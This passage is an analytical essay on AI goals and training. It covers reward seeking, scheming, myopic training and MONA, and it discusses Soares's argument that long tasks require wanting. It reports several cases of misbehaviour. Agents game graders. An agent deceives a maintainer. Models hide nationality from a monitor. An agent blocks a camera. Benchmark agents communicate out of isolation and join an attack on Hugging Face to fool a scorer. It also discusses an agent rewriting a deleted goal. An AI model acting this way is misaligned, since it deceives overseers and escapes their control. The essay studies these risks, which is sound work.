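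This establishes that reward and utility are different things, but not that a trained agent will be indifferent to its reward. Developers could rescale the scores throughout training and still end up with an agent that wants high ones. Drexler himself warns that such systems can be dangerous. His example is a system with internet access whose objective is to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It could profit by betting on a fall in prices and then crashing a power grid.

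Alexander Turner reached a similar view in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. He argued that reward strengthens whatever thinking led up to it. If people reward an agent for putting rubbish in a bin, the agent is probably attending to rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens habits that concern them. The agent could become very good at tidying without ever wanting the reward.

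### How training could produce score-seekers

Turner's argument depends on what the agent is attending to when it receives the reward, and imperfect scoring can change that. Suppose the coding agent can repair 80 programs out of 100, and could get a faulty program past the tests in 5 of the other 20. An agent that aims to produce working programs will pass the tests 80 times, while one that aims to pass the tests will do so 85 times. If the agent occasionally aims to pass the tests, training will strengthen that aim. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls systems that end up with this aim "reward-on-the-episode seekers".

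The difference matters to Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he meant AI systems pursuing goals would be in control and people would be powerless to stop them, and that he put the chance at about 50% if development continues as fast as possible. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and his host, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, argued that training gives AI an incentive to score highly and does not teach it to help people, and said that AI systems were learning to game the grading.

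Better grading is the obvious remedy. Christiano expects it to help for the next few generations of models, but in Patel's (2026) interview, *Paul Christiano*, he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. One difficulty is that systems can recognise a test, as Christiano says in Gibbs (2026), *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. The article also reports his view that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they infer the evaluator is looking for.

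The claim that training rewards high scores is hard to dispute, but it doesn't by itself explain why an agent would attempt a takeover. An agent that cares only about its score in the current episode has no use for power after the episode ends, though it might do a lot of damage before then. Christiano's own example was an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude that deceived a human software maintainer who stood in the way of its assigned challenge. An agent might do that because it wanted a high score, because it wanted to complete the challenge, or because it had plans extending well beyond the episode.

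### An action that pays off next time

Suppose the coding agent normally scores 10. It can spend part of its run writing a tool that doesn't help with the current job and leave it on the owner's machine. This lowers its score by 1 point in this episode and raises it by 3 in the next.

| | First episode | Second episode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never writes the tool | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Writes it in the first episode | 9 | 13 | 22 |

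An agent might score 10 points in an episode by doing ordinary work, or 9 by writing a tool that adds 3 points to its score in the next episode. An agent that cared about its total score across both episodes would write the tool. Training that scores each episode separately discourages this, because 9 is less than 10 in the first episode, and the algorithm credits the extra 3 points to whatever the agent does in the second. With the tool in place, the agent gets 13 for ordinary work and 12 for writing another tool, so training again favours ordinary work. Researchers call this kind of training myopic.

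That reasoning can fail even if nobody changes the scoring. Suppose developers train several versions of the agent and keep the one with the best average score over a month. A version that writes a tool in every run averages 9 + 3 = 12, while one that never does averages 10. The developers keep the version that writes tools, even though every update within an episode discouraged writing them.

A coincidence between one run and the next can have the same effect. Let *r* be the chance that the agent does in this run what it did in the last one, and suppose the algorithm doesn't take into account whether a tool was already there. On average it then sees

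9 + 3*r* points after writing a tool, and 10 + 3(1 − *r*) after not writing one.

If the agent's choices are independent, with *r* = 0.5, these come to 10.5 for writing the tool and 11.5 for not writing it, and training discourages the tool as it should. If *r* = 0.9, they come to 11.7 and 10.3, so writing the tool looks better, because runs that write the tool tend to follow runs that also wrote it. This happens whenever *r* is above 2/3.

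Memory that carries over makes such coincidences likely. If the agent keeps a file of notes and one of them recommends leaving a tool for the next run, the note and the tool will usually turn up together. Runs with the note score higher, so training may strengthen the habit of following notes like it. (If developers score a whole chain of jobs together, they are rewarding the tool openly.)

### Tests for hidden incentives

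Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small tests for this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner would not learn that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive.

In one test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating costs 1/2 now and yields 1 at the next step:

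| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

A learner that always defects gets −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. But defecting is better at any single step, so a learner that optimises only its present reward should defect. Learners trained with REINFORCE alone almost always defected.

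Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. Many populations learned to cooperate, although each learner still updated only on its present reward. Cooperation was more common when populations were large and selection was frequent.

Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop covered a single step, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suspected that coincidence also played a part, as in the example with *r*, and tested each mechanism separately. To test the longer horizon, they used an outer loop that added up rewards, which produced cooperation over several steps but not over one. To test coincidence, they used Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action, without an outer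 loop. It settled at 80 to 90 per cent cooperation in three of five runs.

They also simulated a news service in which showing people an article changes their interests and their loyalty to the service. The outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users faster. It changed them less than ordinary training did when accuracy was low, and more only when accuracy was above about 60 per cent. This suggests that the behaviour of weak systems may not predict that of strong ones.

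To remedy this, they rotated learners among copies of the environment, so that a learner that made a sacrifice in one copy would not be there to benefit. In the small tests, this brought cooperation close to the ordinary level, although it still reached as much as 20 per cent in small populations with very frequent selection. The remedy did not work well in the simulated news service.

These experiments show that training can reward effects beyond the episode even when developers score each episode separately. They don't show a system acquiring a goal about later episodes, because a learner with one parameter can't think about the future. Drexler describes something very like an outer loop when he says that learning algorithms compete for developers' approval, with developers keeping some and discarding others. Companies choose among trained models in a similar way, and so do their customers.

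### Task, score or something later

An agent trained on separate repair jobs might end up pursuing the repair, the score, or some beyond-episode goal, meaning a goal about what happens after the run. On most jobs all three recommend fixing the program. They come apart in cases like these:

| Situation | Agent pursuing the task | Agent pursuing the score | Agent with a beyond-episode goal |
|---|---|---|---|
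| A faulty test rejects a correct repair | Keeps the repair and reports the test | Changes the program so that it passes | Makes it pass if a good score helps later |
| Losing 1 point now brings 3 next time | Declines | Declines | Accepts if those later points serve its goal |
| The run is about to end and the result is settled | Has nothing more to gain | Has nothing more to gain | May still have something to arrange |

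Carlsmith distinguishes the "intuitive" episode, the unit that developers have in mind, from the "incentivised" episode, the period over which training actually pressures the system to get results. In the tool example, choosing versions by their monthly average extends the incentivised episode to a month, while the intuitive one remains eight hours. Training would then have incentivised a goal that reaches into next week.

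The harder case is a goal that extends beyond even the incentivised episode. Carlsmith gives two ways this could happen. In one, the system learns a goal with no time limit. An agent that comes to value working programs may value next week's programs as well as tonight's, because valuing only tonight's would nearly always have led to the same actions during training.

The other way depends on the system understanding that it is in training. If it has a long-term goal and knows that developers alter or discard versions that score badly, it has a reason to score well now so that it can pursue that goal later. Carlsmith calls this scheming. A very wide variety of long-term goals would motivate it, so if training tends to find goals that produce high scores, many of the candidates may be long-term goals of this kind.

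However, training penalises a long-term goal whenever it leads the agent to give up points in the current episode. Developers can offer such temptations deliberately and train against agents that accept them. A schemer would also have to work out why a good score serves its distant goal. An agent that simply wants the score can skip that reasoning, so training may favour it. Scheming is also pointless if further training will replace the goal anyway. Because training proceeds by small changes, a long-term goal would have to improve the score a little even when half-formed. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at roughly 25 per cent for goal-directed systems that are sophisticated enough to scheme and are trained by ordinary methods.

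The argument about missing time limits seems the more worrying of the two for an agent like the coding agent, because it doesn't require the agent to understand its training. It also exposes a weakness in resets. If developers wipe everything between episodes, the agent never gets a chance to trade its score in one episode for a gain in a later one, so training neither rewards nor penalises a beyond-episode goal. Temptation tests would add the penalty, but only for agents that fail to recognise them as tests.

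### Shortening the horizon further

Training can also use a time horizon shorter than the episode. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied this in *MONA* as a way to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. They focused on multi-step hacks, where an early action sets up a later payoff.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action for its immediate reward plus the expected rewards of later steps. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", drops the later rewards and adds an overseer's opinion:

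ordinary value = *r*(now) + expected later rewards

MONA value = *r*(now) + approval(now)

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Suppose an early step earns a reward of −1 and leads to a reward of 3 later in the same episode. Ordinary training credits the step with +2 and encourages it, regardless of how it produces the later reward. Under MONA, the step is worth −1 plus the approval, so the agent learns it only if the overseer foresees at least 1 point of benefit. Farquhar and colleagues prove, for a formal model of the two methods, that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets now.

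The MONA paper compares MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the one closest to the coding agent, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. In the first step, the model earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem. With ordinary training, it wrote tests that were correct but far too easy, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

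Another language model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then judge them from the rewritten text alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality indirectly and scored higher than was possible without that information. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

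In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so mentioning nationality earned a reward. The model under ordinary training still conveyed nationality indirectly. The researchers suspect it already tended not to mention nationality before this training began. That fits Turner's view fairly well, since the reward could strengthen only behaviour the model tended to try.

The third setting was a grid where an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box. If pushing in one box takes 10 steps, and blocking the camera and pushing in two takes 25, the total rewards are 0.90 and 1.75. Agents that optimised far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates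 less accurate, the agent had to look somewhat further ahead to perform well, but they could still find a horizon that gave good performance without the hack.

MONA doesn't help with hacks that take one step, such as writing a program that lists the answers the tests expect. It also gives up strategies that are good for reasons the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give as an example the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo made against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts at the time. They don't recommend the method for current systems.

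The approval must not depend on results, either. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on what happened after a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, the model again learned to convey nationality. Krueger and colleagues found something similar with outer loops. A developer who trained ten versions with MONA and released the one with the best final results would be selecting for outcomes again, which would probably weaken the protection. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that removing the incentive for a goal doesn't guarantee that the model lacks that goal, since it could come from elsewhere, such as a "character" that the developers gave the model.

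### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident wanted

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of bounded hacking tasks. Each agent had one target program and a limited budget, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt read the agents' recorded reasoning, with the help of other AI agents, for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

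Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete in the permitted way, and were looking for a general method of getting the benchmark's automated scorer to pass them anyway. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in learning about the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping their peers. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not check these classifications in detail. The agents often noted that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. So most of them look more like agents pursuing the score than the task as their instructions described it.

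But several agents then ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, to get information for the others. An agent that wanted only its own score would not have done this. Many of these volunteers believed that they had already disqualified themselves, and one reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." That explains why the agent had little to lose, but not why it made the sacrifice, since a maximiser of its own score would be indifferent once it had nothing left to lose.

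An agent would need to care only a little about the others to volunteer. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and an experiment would remove that chance but raise the chances of 300 other agents by 1 percentage point each. The experiment would then produce 3 extra passes on average. The agent should volunteer if it gives another agent's pass more than 0.05/3, or about 1.7 per cent, of the weight it gives its own. Not every agent volunteered. One prepared an experiment but dropped it minutes before submitting, because the risk to its own task seemed too large for what the others would learn.

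All this may have been persistence at a task. The investigators called the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents the "highly-persistent internal model", and a researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. An agent like that, stuck on an impossible job and surrounded by requests for help, might treat the group's project as its own job. The agents also seldom seemed interested in hiding from humans, as agents with a long-term plan might be. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, goes further and denies that the incident is evidence of rogue AI. Archer describes language models as "plot extenders", which continue whatever their context has started and cannot step back to question it.

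That last claim seems too strong, because agents could question the plan, even if few did. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it, and another that vetoed a peer's proposal to email a researcher because it thought that would cross a line.

The other reading is that the agents had acquired a new kind of goal, the success of the group. Some handed over their work as their own runs were ending, and some set up experiments whose results would arrive only after they had stopped. The group's success is a beyond-episode goal by the definition used here, though perhaps a very narrow one, since it mostly meant the other agents passing the same benchmark.

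Training may have accidentally encouraged agents to help each other. Wijk and colleagues note that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. A board lets one run raise another run's score, much as the tool does in the two-episode example. Runs in which agents helped each other may have scored better on average, and training would then have strengthened the helping. This is a guess, because the investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose. One test would be to give the same model a solvable task and a request from another agent for help with something that no scorer will see. An agent that was only being persistent should finish its own task first.

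## Whether long tasks require lasting goals

Many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident treated the limits on their task as obstacles to get around. Three years earlier, Nate Soares of MIRI had argued that we should expect this from any system that can do long tasks, because such a system keeps meeting obstacles and has to return to its target after each one.

### Soares's argument

Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argued that language models' lack of wants and their weakness at long projects were more or less the same fact. He was replying to people who said that language models had turned out not to want much, and that anyone who had predicted agentic AI should change their mind. By "wanting" he means only that a system brings about some outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. We wouldn't say that a blender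 wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges and crawled to the pantry for apples.

Long tasks favour systems that can recover from errors, which means getting back on course towards some goal. Suppose the coding agent takes 1,000 steps, and each has a 1 per cent chance of knocking it off course. If it never recovers, it finishes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If it notices and repairs 95 per cent of these errors, the chance of an unrepaired error falls to 0.05 per cent per step, and it finishes 61 per cent of the time. On a ten-step task, the same repair rate raises its chance of finishing only from 90 to 99.5 per cent.

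Soares also claimed, with what he said was even less argument, that a system may steer towards a target other than the one its developers trained it on. Early humans behaved as if they wanted to spread their genes, but the invention of birth control showed that they had wanted other things that usually led to children. A system trained on long tasks might likewise pursue something its developers never intended and become very good at overcoming obstacles, which would include any attempt to shut it down.

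A later reviewer of the post accepted its main point but thought it fell well short of showing that disaster is likely. For example, a system could also want to act with integrity and put that ahead of its other goals when they conflict. The reviewer also noted that people worried about AI are reassured that models don't pursue long projects persistently, while investors complain about this and are paying to change it.

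### What the next prompt changes

Christiano replied that language-model agents already work around obstacles when asked to achieve X, and that nobody disputes this. The risk depends on what the same system does when asked to achieve Y. If it works just as well towards Y, its owner can control what it "wants" by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI risk depend heavily on people being unable to control or test what a system wants, so he thought Soares had switched between two meanings of "want".

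Christiano expected more capable systems to want things in the worrying sense. He thought that a system that earns high reward in many contexts is especially likely to want reward, or something that reliably goes with it. But he tied this to general competence rather than the length of tasks, and said that each new language model provides evidence about it. He asked Soares which task a system without wants could never do, and complained that Soares's view led to no clear predictions.

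Daniel Kokotajlo defended a milder version of Soares's position. He claimed that success at long tasks goes together with having wants, but did not endorse the claim that success without wants would be a contradiction or an extreme surprise. He thought that language models, when suitably prompted and connected to tools, want things to some degree. He considered it a separate question whether people can see and control those wants, and one that we shouldn't settle by definition. Christiano answered that it would be clearer to say that language-model agents already pursue goals, and that this would become frightening if they grew more competent and their goals conflicted with ours. Kokotajlo said that this was almost exactly how he usually put it.

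By the end, they disagreed about little except Soares's wording. The substantive issue is whether a target that lasts only until the next prompt is the kind of wanting that makes a system dangerous. Christiano's distinction seems decisive for a takeover that takes months of preparation, because a system that drops its target every eight hours can't carry out such a plan unless something else preserves it. The distinction matters much less for damage within a single run, since an agent that breaks into a stranger's computers to finish tonight's repair does the same harm whether or not it would accept a different task tomorrow.

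Another participant saw reason for optimism about the agents of 2023, because people had used prompts and ordinary software to build the part that kept them on target, and could read the agents' intermediate goals in their written reasoning. The participant granted that this would no longer hold if most of an agent's power came from extensive reinforcement learning. That has since become a real concern, because reinforcement learning has driven the recent gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But this doesn't show that the agents' targets now outlast their prompts, because developers train on thousands of different tasks, and an agent that kept pursuing the last one would score badly on the next.

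### An engine on paper and an engine that runs

Suppose an AI system receives a specification for an engine's power, weight and fuel consumption, and returns a design. In another version of the task, it has to get the engine built, which takes six months and involves forty deliveries from suppliers who may be late or go out of business.

The design task may not require much wanting. A participant in a related discussion suggested that a large enough network might produce a design in a single pass, as language models often do when answering a question. Human engineers would then build a prototype, find out what the specification had left out, and submit a better specification. The participant contrasted this with Yudkowsky's view that serious engineering requires trying ideas, seeing them fail and revising them, which is itself a way of overcoming obstacles.

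Even if Yudkowsky is right, the system meets all the obstacles within a single run. It might find that a simulated cylinder overheats, change the cooling and simulate it again, always aiming to meet the specification. Once it delivers the drawings, it has no goal left to pursue. Only the engineers keep the goal of a working engine from one run to the next.

Getting the engine built is harder to divide up in this way. If each of the forty deliveries can arrive on time, arrive late or fail, there are 3⁴⁰ possible histories (about 12 billion billion), too many for anyone to plan for each in advance. Soares made the same point about chess, where a machine can't list all its moves before the game, so it has to keep looking at the board. Something must therefore keep the target for six months and work out what to do when the foundry closes.

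But that something could be a project file and a series of daily runs, rather than a single AI system with a six-month goal. Every morning, the owner could start a fresh run, give it the file, and ask what to do next to get the engine built. The whole arrangement wants an engine in Soares's sense, since it keeps returning to that target whatever the suppliers do, but each run only has to give a good answer about one day. If the owner cancels the project and deletes the file, the next morning's run won't pursue the engine.

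An agent that was trained with rewards for finished engines and works on the project continuously could behave in exactly the same way until the owner cancels the project. It might then stop, or it might treat the cancellation as another obstacle to work around, like the foundry's bankruptcy. We could tell these cases apart only by withdrawing the target halfway through and seeing whether the agent keeps spending money on castings.

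Developers could also train for the daily version directly. One proposal in the 2023 exchange was to have a person review each hour of a six-month project and rate how useful the actions looked. This resembles MONA's approval signal and has the same drawback, which is that the system misses good moves the reviewer doesn't understand. Whether the loss would be small enough for companies to accept is an open empirical question. Soares's argument establishes that a process that finishes long tasks has to keep its target, but not that the target has to be inside the network.

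### Measured persistence

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far models use the abilities they have towards a goal they are given. This differs from the formal measures described earlier, which give a low score to a system that tries hard but lacks the skill. Their definition is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result),

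where the achievable result is what the model would get if it made full use of its abilities.

In one task, a model has to choose two blocks from a set and build the tallest tower it can. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model could reach 17 cm with its best measuring but only reaches 16.4 cm, it has gained 1.4 cm of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.7. To estimate what a model could achieve, the researchers had it only estimate a block's height, recorded its errors, and simulated a builder who makes the same errors and picks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest.

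Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. The growing length of the conversation didn't explain the drop. No model was fully goal-directed on the tasks that involved measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close.

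Another task more closely resembles the obstacles Soares describes. The model had to plan two towers of equal height and then build them, while the environment replaced 20 per cent of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as when they only had to build. GPT-4o built almost perfectly when that was its only task, but lost that advantage in the larger one.

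The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness on all four main tasks. The order also largely matched how readily they rebuilt a tower of 15 blocks after it fell, except for the Gemini models. This suggests that persistence is a fairly general trait of a model, as Soares would expect. But a model's goal-directedness was not strongly related to its skill, so it wasn't just another measure of skill. The prompt also had some effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

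Everitt and colleagues point out that they measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, not of any goal a model may have acquired in training. Their evidence therefore concerns the kind of wanting that Christiano considers controllable. The evidence is also old, since they tested eight models in March and April 2025, and it excludes reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies.

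*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* looked for simple abilities that underlie success at long tasks, and proposed persistence, dexterity and adaptability as candidates. Models' scores on a simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. Three other simple tests had correlations above 0.8. We should see these results if Soares is right that long tasks reward adjusting to surprises, but also if Christiano is right, because a model could adjust in pursuit of whatever target the prompt sets. The correlations could also come from general capability, which improves nearly every score.

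### Erratic and systematic errors

If long tasks made models into steady pursuers of goals, we might expect the mistakes they still make on such tasks to be steady too. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same questions many times, usually at least 30, and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. The share of the total error that comes from variance is what they call error-incoherence. On programming problems, they recorded which of a problem's tests the model's code passed in each run. Suppose two agents each fail one test out of two on average:

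| Agent | Fails test 1 | Fails test 2 | Total error | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always | Never | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Half the time | Half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Agent A makes the same mistake every time. Half of agent B's error is scatter, and running it again will often fix the problem.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. In all of them, error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs longer than the median were much more incoherent than shorter ones, but about as accurate. Asking a model to reason for longer had a much weaker effect, and usually reduced incoherence slightly.

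Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As these networks grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

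Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their measurements support the claim about accidents better than the claim about wrong goals, because an agent without a wrong goal can still make the same mistake every time if it lacks some piece of knowledge. For example, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. If it passed that last group half the time, only a sixth of its error was variance, and most of its failures were on the tasks it always failed, presumably because they were too hard for it.

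Erratic behaviour doesn't rule out a goal either. An agent could try to get more computers by a different method in every run, and fail in a different way each time. If it succeeded at something its owner never wanted, a test with a known right answer might not count that as an error. The researchers worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve and their other errors shrink. Christiano fears this situation too, but the researchers' tasks were meant to exclude it.

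The paper's account of variance also supports Soares's view more than its conclusion suggests. It explains that variance builds up over a long run unless something actively corrects it, which is why Soares expects successful systems to correct themselves. Averaging *E* answers is one such correction, and it cut the variance to 1/*E*. But an agent ordering castings for an engine can't place the order 32 times and keep the average, so it has to notice and fix its mistakes. So although models that fail long tasks may well be a hot mess, models that finish them have probably become somewhat steadier.

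Measuring the goals of such models will be harder. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good aims as models improve, since a system with other aims may be helpful because that serves those aims.

### Tools, agents and competition

If long tasks don't require lasting goals, people could choose not to build systems that have them. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early version of this proposal in 2012. He distinguished an agent, which works out the best action and carries it out, from a tool, which works out the best action and shows it to the user. Google Maps, for instance, calculates a route and shows it to the driver. Karnofsky thought that MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had neglected the possibility that very advanced AI could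 work as a tool.

Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is a misleading guide to more general planners. A driver can understand a route at a glance, and everyone agrees that a shorter journey is better. A plan to cure a disease might have thousands of steps and countless side effects, and the tool would have to select which to mention. Selecting well would require a model of what its users care about, and building one is a large part of the problem the tool was supposed to avoid. The objection also applies to the engine design, because the engineers can't check every consequence of a design they couldn't have produced themselves.

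The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that tools would in any case come under pressure to become agents. One reason is that human approval is slow. If the coding agent takes 400 steps and a person spends thirty seconds approving each, the approvals take three hours and twenty minutes. Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that chooses its own experiments and decides where to spend its computing time learns more than one that only receives data, just as a programmer who can run the tests will find a fault faster than one who can only read the code.

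The spread of coding agents has largely proved Gwern right that tools would give way to agents. But both of his reasons concern who carries out the steps, and an agent that acts freely for eight hours and then stops satisfies them. They give developers no comparable reason to build agents whose goals last after the work is delivered. His argument therefore weakens Drexler's proposal less than Karnofsky's, because Drexler's services may include agents.

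Drexler made the economic case against general agents in a section of *Reframing Superintelligence* titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). He argued that techniques good enough to produce a general agent would also produce services for every task, including developing new services. A company that wants engines could then buy design, purchasing and negotiation as separate services, and a general agent would add risk but little that anyone would pay for.

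This seems to underrate the value of continuity. METR warns that its tasks suit a newcomer, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with a project. A purchasing service that starts afresh every morning has no record that one foundry always promises delivery in two weeks and takes five. The owner can add this to the project file, but only after noticing that it matters. Developers therefore have an incentive to build systems that remember. A system can remember a foundry's delays without having a goal of its own, but such memory removes one of the barriers between episodes.

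Critics also object that safe services don't protect anyone from other people's unsafe agents. If each of fifty developers independently has a 5 per cent chance of building an open-ended agent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. If such agents earn more money than services, the careful developers will also lose customers. Drexler answered that a world with highly capable security services could be prepared for a dangerous agent before one appeared. This depends on the services arriving first and on people using them for defence. The objection is serious for anyone who relies on Drexler's model as a safety plan, but it doesn't affect his claim that a bounded system can do long and difficult work.

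### Task lengths and standing access in late 2026

The models that Soares and Christiano argued about in 2023 were poor at long projects, but this has changed quickly. METR measures a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

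The growth trend in AI time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for uncertainty in human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in human time.

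An AI system can't reach a long time horizon on METR's measure by completing many short tasks, because METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair reveals a new problem. This is very close to what Soares had in mind, so wanting in his behavioural sense has clearly increased. But each task comes with a prompt and a test of success, and the measurements don't show what the agent would do if someone withdrew the task halfway through.

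Models do much worse on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's own records, at a success rate of 80 per cent. The estimates were 33 times the horizon on real tasks at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google. Faisal gives the real horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Newsroom America reports that METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. These failures may reflect poor judgement more than a lack of persistence, so they are only weak evidence about wanting in Soares's sense.

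Meanwhile, companies have begun to sell personal agents with standing access to a user's email and accounts, and with a memory that lasts from one request to the next. The three properties of Drexler's services now come apart in actual products:

| System | Bounded task and resources | Separate episodes | Fixed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with an eight-hour limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
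| Agent on a task of several days | Yes, if its owner sets a budget | Yes, but each is long | Usually |
| Coding agent that keeps notes between jobs | Yes, for each job | Scored separately, but not reset | Usually |
| Personal agent with standing access | Only for single requests | No clear end | Usually |

Most of these systems remain stable in Drexler's sense. Whether a system is bounded now depends on how its owner sets up the job. The separation between episodes has weakened most, largely because customers find memory useful.

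A personal agent that handles twenty requests a day completes 7,300 in a year, but if each is a short job, Soares's argument doesn't imply that the agent has a year-long goal. The instruction "keep my household costs as low as you can", however, has no end point, more access would nearly always help the agent follow it, and every refusal by a bank or a landlord is an obstacle. The agent still passes Christiano's test as long as that instruction is a line in a file that the user can read and delete, but it would fail if it kept cutting costs after the user deleted the line.

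## Self-modification in systems whose weights are fixed

Self-modification is any change that a system makes to its own parameters, program, memory or goals, as opposed to updates made by people or other systems. For example, if a user deleted the instruction to cut household costs from a personal agent's file, an agent that still had this goal could write the instruction back. This would change the agent's future behaviour but not its trained parameters, or weights.

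### Why a maximiser would protect its goals

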